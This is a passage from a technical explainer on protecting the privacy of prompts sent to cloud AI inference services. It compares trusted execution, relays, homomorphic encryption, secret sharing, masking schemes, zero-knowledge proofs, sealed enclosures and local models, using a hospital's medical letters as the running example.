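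An auditor can then read the source, compile it, hash the result and compare that hash with those in the public log and the attestation report. If all three match, the server started the program that the auditor read. If a company publishes only the compiled program, as Apple does for much of its system, researchers have to analyse machine code. They can still find flaws, but it takes more time and skill, and a small hidden change is easier to overlook.

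Reproducibility has limits too. NEAR AI published its configuration, where anyone could see that the password was missing. Kang's group wants mathematical proof that a program cannot leak, and has produced it for small cases. The group proved that the compiled code of one simple inference program can write output only to a single approved channel. Another of its systems covers a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Commercial inference software is far more complicated and changes much more often.

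### OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest AI laboratories have started to offer privacy protections stronger than a contract, but most are new or unfinished. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes prompts that stay encrypted outside isolated, attested hardware, which OpenAI says it cannot see into. Ordinary ChatGPT users do not get this protection. Private Inference is in alpha and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026).

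OpenAI's other project, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across many requests. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the customer's content stays on systems that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated software examines the content and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

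OpenAI claims that "OpenAI personnel" do not get the content, which is narrower than claiming that nobody can read it. Some machine has to decrypt the text before the software can analyse it, and an intruder on that machine could also read the text unless a TEE protects it.

Anthropic announced a similar free plan for businesses in September, which 凤凰网 abbreviates as EFS. Stored data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, and warnings from automatic monitoring go to the customer without review by Anthropic's staff. This protects the stored data well, but the model still has to work on plaintext, so the keys do not protect against someone who can read the inference server's memory. Anthropic's published work on that problem is the design guide it wrote with Pattern Labs in 2025. The guide explains how a confidential service could work and does not necessarily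 describe what protects Claude today.

### Relays that hide the sender

Apple, Google and Meta all try to hide from their servers who sent a request. Each routes requests through a relay, a server run by an outside company. The user's device encrypts the request to the service's key before sending it to the relay. The relay receives the user's internet address but can't read the request, and the service receives the request from the relay's address. Connecting a person with a prompt therefore requires information from both companies.

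The service still has to know that the sender is entitled to use it. Apple solves this with blind signatures, which work like a stamp pressed through a sealed envelope. In the basic version, the device picks a random token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the company *m*·*r*^*e*, where *e* is part of the company's public key. The company checks the user's account and applies its private key *d*:

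(*m*·*r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* · *r* (modulo *n*)

The device divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on a token the company has never seen. When the device later presents the token through the relay, the company can tell that it signed the token but not for whom.

Timing can undermine the anonymity a relay provides. If one message enters the relay and one leaves a few milliseconds later, someone watching both sides can match them. NCC Group found a timing leak of this kind in Google's relay that could identify users under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the service at once, which is reasonable when the relay is busy but less so when few people are using it.

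A relay also can't remove names from the text. The hospital's discharge letters contain the patient's name and date of birth, so anyone who reads one knows who the patient is.

### Non-targetability

Relays and blind signatures serve a wider goal called non-targetability, which means an attacker should be unable to steer a chosen user's requests to a compromised server. A load balancer cannot route one person's requests differently if it has no information about who sent them.

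Suppose an attacker has compromised 5 of a service's 10,000 servers, and the service sends each request to a random one. A single request has a 5 in 10,000 chance of exposure, or 0.05%. For a user who sends 2,000 requests, the chance that the attacker reads at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

On average, the attacker reads one of that user's 2,000 requests. Without non-targetability, an attacker who could direct the user's traffic would need only one compromised server to read all 2,000. To read half of them under random routing, the attacker would need to compromise 5,000 servers, which would take far more resources and be much more likely to attract attention.

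Random routing thus gives good protection to a particular person an attacker wants to monitor. It does almost nothing for users as a group, because the attacker collects 0.05% of all requests regardless of routing, or 50,000 a day if the service handles 100 million.

The calculation also makes some assumptions that a real service may not meet:

- One request can contain a whole conversation. A server that keeps nothing between messages needs the device to resend the earlier ones each time, so the last request of a long chat exposes all of it.
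- The choice may be smaller than 10,000. If a service sends one country's requests to only 50 servers, and the 5 compromised ones are among them, each request has a 10% chance of exposure. After 22 requests, the chance that the attacker has read at least one is about 90%.
- More than one server may be able to decrypt a request. Apple's devices encrypt to a group of servers so that any of them can answer. If a group had 10 members, it would include a compromised one 0.5% of the time, and an attacker who also controlled the load balancer could choose that member.

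Apple's design partly addresses the last problem by withholding the user's identity from the load balancer. An attacker can then raise one person's exposure only by raising everyone's.

### When monitoring passes conversations to staff

Many services check conversations for abuse, and in some cases a person reads the text. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under zero data retention (ZDR), because US law requires it to report such material. OpenRouter planned to start screening all traffic, including ZDR requests, for this material on 27 October 2026, and may keep flagged content for human review.

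These exceptions have strong reasons behind them, but they limit what a company can truthfully claim. If the inference program can send a flagged conversation to staff, the claim "nobody can read your prompts" is false. The company can say only that nobody reads them unless the software flags them. A TEE does not remove the exception, because the program that forwards the conversation is part of the approved software and its measurement will be correct.

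False alarms can expose innocent users' requests to staff. If a filter wrongly flags one request in 100,000, a person who sends 2,000 requests has about a 2% chance that staff will see at least one. At 100 million requests a day, the same filter would send staff 1,000 innocent conversations daily. A hospital would have more reason to worry than most customers, because medical notes and photographs can resemble the material that filters look for.

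Sending staff only a category and a severity level, as OpenAI plans, exposes much less, but it still reveals something about each flagged request to the company. If the company could add categories freely, it could learn whether a conversation mentioned a particular drug or politician without reading it. A government could also order the company to add a category. The list of categories should therefore be part of the measured software, where a change produces a new fingerprint that auditors can question.

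## Ways to rely less on any single chip

All the services described so far decrypt the prompt inside a chip that the user cannot inspect, so a failure of that chip can expose the prompt. Open chip designs would make flaws easier to find, but the chip would still hold the plaintext. Some methods keep the plaintext away from the server or split it among several servers. Others let the user check the server's work, make the machine harder to open, or avoid the cloud.

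### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. In a toy version, the hospital chooses a secret number, 1,001, and hides each value by adding a random multiple of it:

- 5 becomes 5 + 37 × 1,001 = 37,042
- 8 becomes 8 + 52 × 1,001 = 52,060

The server adds the two ciphertexts and returns 89,102. The hospital divides by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 13, so the server has added 5 and 8 without learning either number or the answer. Multiplication also works, since the product of the two ciphertexts leaves a remainder of 40.

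An attacker could break this toy easily. Real schemes also add a small random error to each ciphertext. Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs tens of thousands of approximate numbers into one ciphertext. The server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row on a ciphertext before refreshing it in a slow step called bootstrapping. CKKS also can't divide or compute exponentials directly, so the server approximates these functions with polynomials.

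*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical division of work. The user's computer keeps the key. The server holds the model's weights, and its operator can learn only the length of the text and the computation time. An interposer, a hostile hypervisor or a stolen vendor key would therefore yield no readable prompt, and an operator served with a court order could hand over only ciphertext. The user still has to trust their own computer and the mathematics, and rely on the server to do the calculation correctly. The paper does not cover a server that departs from the protocol, which could use altered weights and return a wrong answer.

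FHE became much faster during 2026. In January, Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reported running Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on eight RTX 4090 gaming GPUs. Processing the prompt took 85 seconds, and each new token took 33. Slides for a talk by Park and colleagues give 15 seconds for the prompt and 1 second per token on eight newer RTX 5090s, the fastest of the year's results. At that speed, a 400-token discharge letter would take about seven minutes, down from 3.7 hours.

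These speeds depend on leaving most of the prompt readable. In the January system, the server processed up to 4,096 tokens, but only the last 128, or roughly 100 words, were encrypted. Park and colleagues consider encrypting the whole prompt impractical. A hospital could send its instructions and letter template in plaintext and encrypt the doctor's note, but the note would have to be short.

Systems that encrypt the whole text are slower. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU, and *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes, depending on the model and the length of the text. Fan and colleagues' system took 366 seconds just to process a 128-token prompt on one H100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this step to 21.6 seconds by using eight GPUs.

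In encrypted inference, the user's computer normally has to stay connected to help choose each token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a server that also chooses the tokens under encryption, which is projected to take 26 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B.

### Splitting a prompt between servers

Instead of encrypting data, secret sharing splits it into shares held by two or more servers, which must not pool them. Suppose the hospital wants to hide a patient's age, 67, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. It gives server A a random number, 412, and server B 655. The two shares add up to 1,067, which wraps around to 67. Either share alone is compatible with any number from 0 to 999, so neither server learns anything about the age.

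The servers can add without exchanging data. If the hospital splits 25 into 830 and 195, server A adds its shares and gets 242, while server B gets 850. These add up to 1,092, which wraps around to 92, the sum of 67 and 25.

Multiplication requires communication, as *SecureRouter* (2026) notes. In a common method, the servers receive in advance shares of two random numbers, *u* and *v*, and of their product. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal only *x* − *u* and *y* − *v*, which look random, and use the identity

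*xy* = *uv* + (*x* − *u*)*v* + (*y* − *v*)*u* + (*x* − *u*)(*y* − *v*).

Each server can then work out its own share of the result. Functions such as exponentials take many more rounds of messages.

An attacker who controls one server gets only random-looking numbers, even with full access to its chips, but anyone who can read both shares can recover the prompt. An intruder who copies one share today could combine it with the other years later if the other server still has it. Most designs assume that the servers follow the protocol. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) states this assumption and notes that protection against servers that cheat needs additional checks.

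Most of the overhead is communication. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems based on secret sharing, homomorphic encryption or both. They report that three-server secret sharing takes 164 seconds and 2.1 GB per token, and project about 27 minutes and 21 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. The largest model in any of the systems had 13 billion parameters, and the protection made inference use 1,000 to 100,000 times more resources.

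Two-server systems are improving, but too slowly to close this gap soon. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made GPU inference 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the previous best system of its kind and reduced communication by 9% to 16%.

### Different vendors in different countries

Secret sharing can split a prompt between two servers so that one vendor's failure is not enough to expose it, a protection that today's protected servers lack. If both servers use the same processor, a flaw or backdoor in it could give an attacker both shares. If one server uses an Intel processor and the other uses an AMD processor, the attacker would have to defeat both. Using the earlier illustrative risk of 2% a year for each vendor, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.04%, plus the chance of an event that affects both.

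Putting the servers in different countries under separate operators makes it harder for a court to obtain both shares, because a court that can order one operator to hand over its share may have no power over the other. But Intel and AMD are both American, so the US government could still put pressure on both vendors even if the servers were in France and Japan. Pairing an American chip with a Chinese one would protect better against governments, since neither state would readily share what it had collected with the other. Few providers would want to manage such a service, and those that did would also have to split the model weights to keep them from the operators.

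Distance makes the communication slower. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues project 18 to 58 GB of traffic per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes on a link of 100 megabits per second, or 14 to 46 seconds on a link a hundred times faster. Each round of messages also takes time to travel between the servers. If one token took 1,000 rounds between Frankfurt and Virginia, at 90 milliseconds each, the servers would spend 90 seconds waiting, regardless of how fast their chips were.

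### Disguising data before it reaches the GPU

A cheaper approach keeps the prompt in a CPU's TEE and sends only disguised numbers to an ordinary GPU. Zhou and colleagues trace the idea to the Slalom system. Suppose the TEE needs to multiply 6 by a weight of 7. It adds a random mask of 100 and sends 106 to the GPU, which multiplies it by 7 and returns 742. The TEE then subtracts 100 × 7 to get 42.

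The intermediate numbers need some disguise because they reveal the text. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) reconstructed prompts from undisguised numbers with almost 80% accuracy. Slalom's masks require rounding the model's numbers to integers, which makes its answers less accurate. SpliTEE avoids this by adding statistical noise to ordinary decimal numbers, but too much noise would leave rounding errors when the system subtracts it. On models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, SpliTEE was nearly twice as fast as running everything on the CPU under Intel TDX.

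That is still much slower than using a protected NVIDIA GPU, which adds less than 7% to the time of most requests, according to Zhou and colleagues. But with hybrid schemes, the user no longer has to trust the GPU vendor to keep the prompt secret. These schemes protect against attackers who read the GPU's memory or its links, but the CPU still holds the plaintext, so the attacks on the CPU's memory and firmware still work. SpliTEE also assumes that the GPU returns correct results.

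The mask is the weak point. To remove it, the TEE needs the product of the mask and the weights. Computing this product for a fresh mask takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. Many designs therefore compute the products for a few masks at startup, perhaps ten, and build all later masks by mixing those few in random proportions.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that this shortcut breaks some of these systems. In the simplest case, every mask is a random multiple *a* of the pair (1, 3), so the GPU receives *x* + *a* and *y* + 3*a*. Three times the first number minus the second is 3*x* − *y*, which no longer contains the mask. A real model has thousands of numbers at each step, so if only ten masks are stored, an attacker who has worked out what they have in common can recover most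 combinations of those numbers.

Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover the secrets protecting one layer of Llama-3 8B in about six minutes, and found that the method also worked on models with 405 billion parameters. A second attack defeated integrity checks in which the TEE hides test questions among the real data, because the attacker could recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Neither attack requires a flaw in the TEE.

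The first attack exposed weights, and neither attack recovered a user's prompt, but some schemes that protect prompts reuse masks in a similar way. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Talaria, which cut the share of tokens that an attacker could reconstruct to 1.34%, down from over 97.5%. Talaria builds its masks from a single reused base that the GPU knows, so the GPU could apparently use the same algebra to cancel the masks and keep part of the hidden data. The 1.34% figure was measured against known methods of guessing tokens, so it is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who exploits the base.

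### Proving that the answer is correct

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a provider show that it ran a particular model on a particular prompt without revealing the weights. Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the calculation. For example, to test a claim that matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a checker can multiply *B* by a random list of numbers, *r*, then multiply *A* by the result and compare this with *C* times *r*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, and repeating the test a few times with new random lists makes an undetected error very unlikely.

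The name "zero-knowledge" can mislead users, because the proof hides the provider's secrets, while the server that computes the answer still reads the prompt. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) adds that people often use the term for proofs that are short but may hide nothing.

A complete proof would detect a flipped bit in the weights or the altered answers in Eclypsium's experiment, even if the attacker had a chip vendor's signing key. It would not detect an interposer that only copied the prompt.

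Producing these proofs is slow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve, an efficient recent system, takes about 71 to 93 times as long as prefill, the step in which the model processes the prompt. If prefill took half a second, the proof would take about 36 to 47 seconds. FlashProve also proves the result of an integer version of the model, which can differ from the version the provider runs.

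Song's own system, published in November 2026, is designed to fit how production services work. The model runs unmodified, and a background program later proves a random sample of its calculations. The default settings are meant to catch a provider that falsifies at least half of the work. Each sample then has at most a 50% chance of missing the fraud, so the chance that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if a provider tried 2⁶⁴ times to get a set of samples that missed the fraud, its chance of succeeding would be below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

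This method is better suited to catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model than to catching an attacker who changes a dose in a medical letter. That change might affect a single token, far below the 50% limit. Lowering the limit to 10% would require 6.6 times as many samples and still miss a single changed token in a long letter.

Song reports no false alarms in nearly 4 million checks of normal calculations. But a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, even with 153 samples instead of the stricter setting's 315. Tests on models with 4 and 30 billion parameters covered much less of the proof. Song's system fits production software better than FlashProve does, but Song has not demonstrated full proofs on production-sized models.

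### Enclosures that erase their keys

A tamper-responding enclosure protects the machine rather than the data. Banks already use small versions, called hardware security modules, to hold cryptographic keys. In one design, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the circuit board, and a battery-powered sensor monitors the mesh. If someone drills through the mesh or cools the device to preserve the contents of its memory, the sensor erases the keys within a fraction of a second.

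A technician couldn't fit a memory interposer to an AI server inside an enclosure of this kind without destroying the keys. The enclosure would therefore address the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. It would also guard against tampering that a proof of location can't detect, because someone could open a server for an hour without moving it from the right building.

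Keeping keys in a separate security module would not stop attacks through the hypervisor, and flaws in the module's own software can also expose the keys. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 security module by sending it a series of permitted commands, without opening it.

Heat and repairs are the main practical difficulties with sealing AI servers in enclosures. A machine with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so coolant or a lot of air has to pass through the enclosure without leaving a gap for a probe. Opening the enclosure to replace a failed memory module would erase the keys, and someone would have to inspect and certify the server again. The user also has to trust the enclosure's maker and whoever sealed it. An operator that seals its own servers could fit an interposer before sealing them, so an independent inspector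 would have to be present.

### Running a smaller model locally

A hospital could also run a model on its own computers. Cloud employees could then not read the prompt, and nobody could get it by ordering a cloud company to hand it over. A stolen attestation key would also be of little use, because the hospital would not need an attestation report from a remote machine.

A hospital that ran the model on its own hardware would probably still depend on the same chip vendor. A laptop or local server still has a processor from Intel, AMD or Apple, perhaps with an NVIDIA GPU, and runs those companies' closed firmware. The hospital would also become its own operator, responsible for locking the server room and monitoring its administrators. It might even be more exposed to tampering during delivery, because it would be a known buyer.

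The main drawback of running a model locally is lower model quality. At four bits per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 4 GB and fit on an ordinary laptop, but a trillion-parameter model needs 500 GB and therefore several expensive GPUs. The owners of the best closed models also rarely let customers hold the weights. Some hybrid schemes were meant to make that safer by hiding the weights from the computer's owner, but the attacks by Saini and colleagues give providers another reason to refuse.

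Local inference also weakens the case for FHE at its present scale. Anyone who wants to keep their Llama-3-8B prompts private can download the model and run it on a laptop much faster than eight GPUs can run it on encrypted prompts. FHE is more useful when the provider won't release the weights or the user has only a phone.

### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | Still trusted | Cost on current models | Attackers it stops | Attackers who remain |
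|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | User's device; server to compute correctly | 1 second to several minutes per token at 7–8 billion parameters | Anyone reading the server, including the chip vendor | Anyone altering the answer |
| Secret sharing | Servers not to collude | Minutes and gigabytes per token | Anyone reading one server | Anyone who reaches both |
| Disguised data on a GPU | CPU vendor; fresh masks | About half the time of a CPU-only TEE at 3–4 billion parameters | Anyone reading the GPU | Anyone reading the CPU |
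| Zero-knowledge proof | Provider to keep the prompt private | 71–93 times prefill for a full proof | Anyone altering the calculation | Anyone reading the prompt |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Its maker and inspector; chip vendor | Cooling, repairs and inspection | Technicians, after sealing | Software attackers; chip vendor |
| Local inference | Chip vendor; own staff | A smaller model | Cloud operator and its staff | Malware; tampering in delivery |

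Some of these methods could be combined to address each other's weaknesses. Two secret-sharing servers could each run in a TEE from a different vendor, so that even dishonest operators working together would have to break both TEEs to combine the shares. In a hybrid system, an enclosure could surround only the CPU and memory. The hot GPU could stay outside because its data would be masked, provided that the masks are fresh. Adding a proof of correctness to homomorphic encryption would protect both the prompt and the answer, but the server would have to prove a calculation that is already thousands of times larger than normal inference.

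For now, the hospital can reduce its exposure more simply by using a local model for routine letters and sending only difficult cases to a protected cloud service. A failure of that service would then expose fewer patients.
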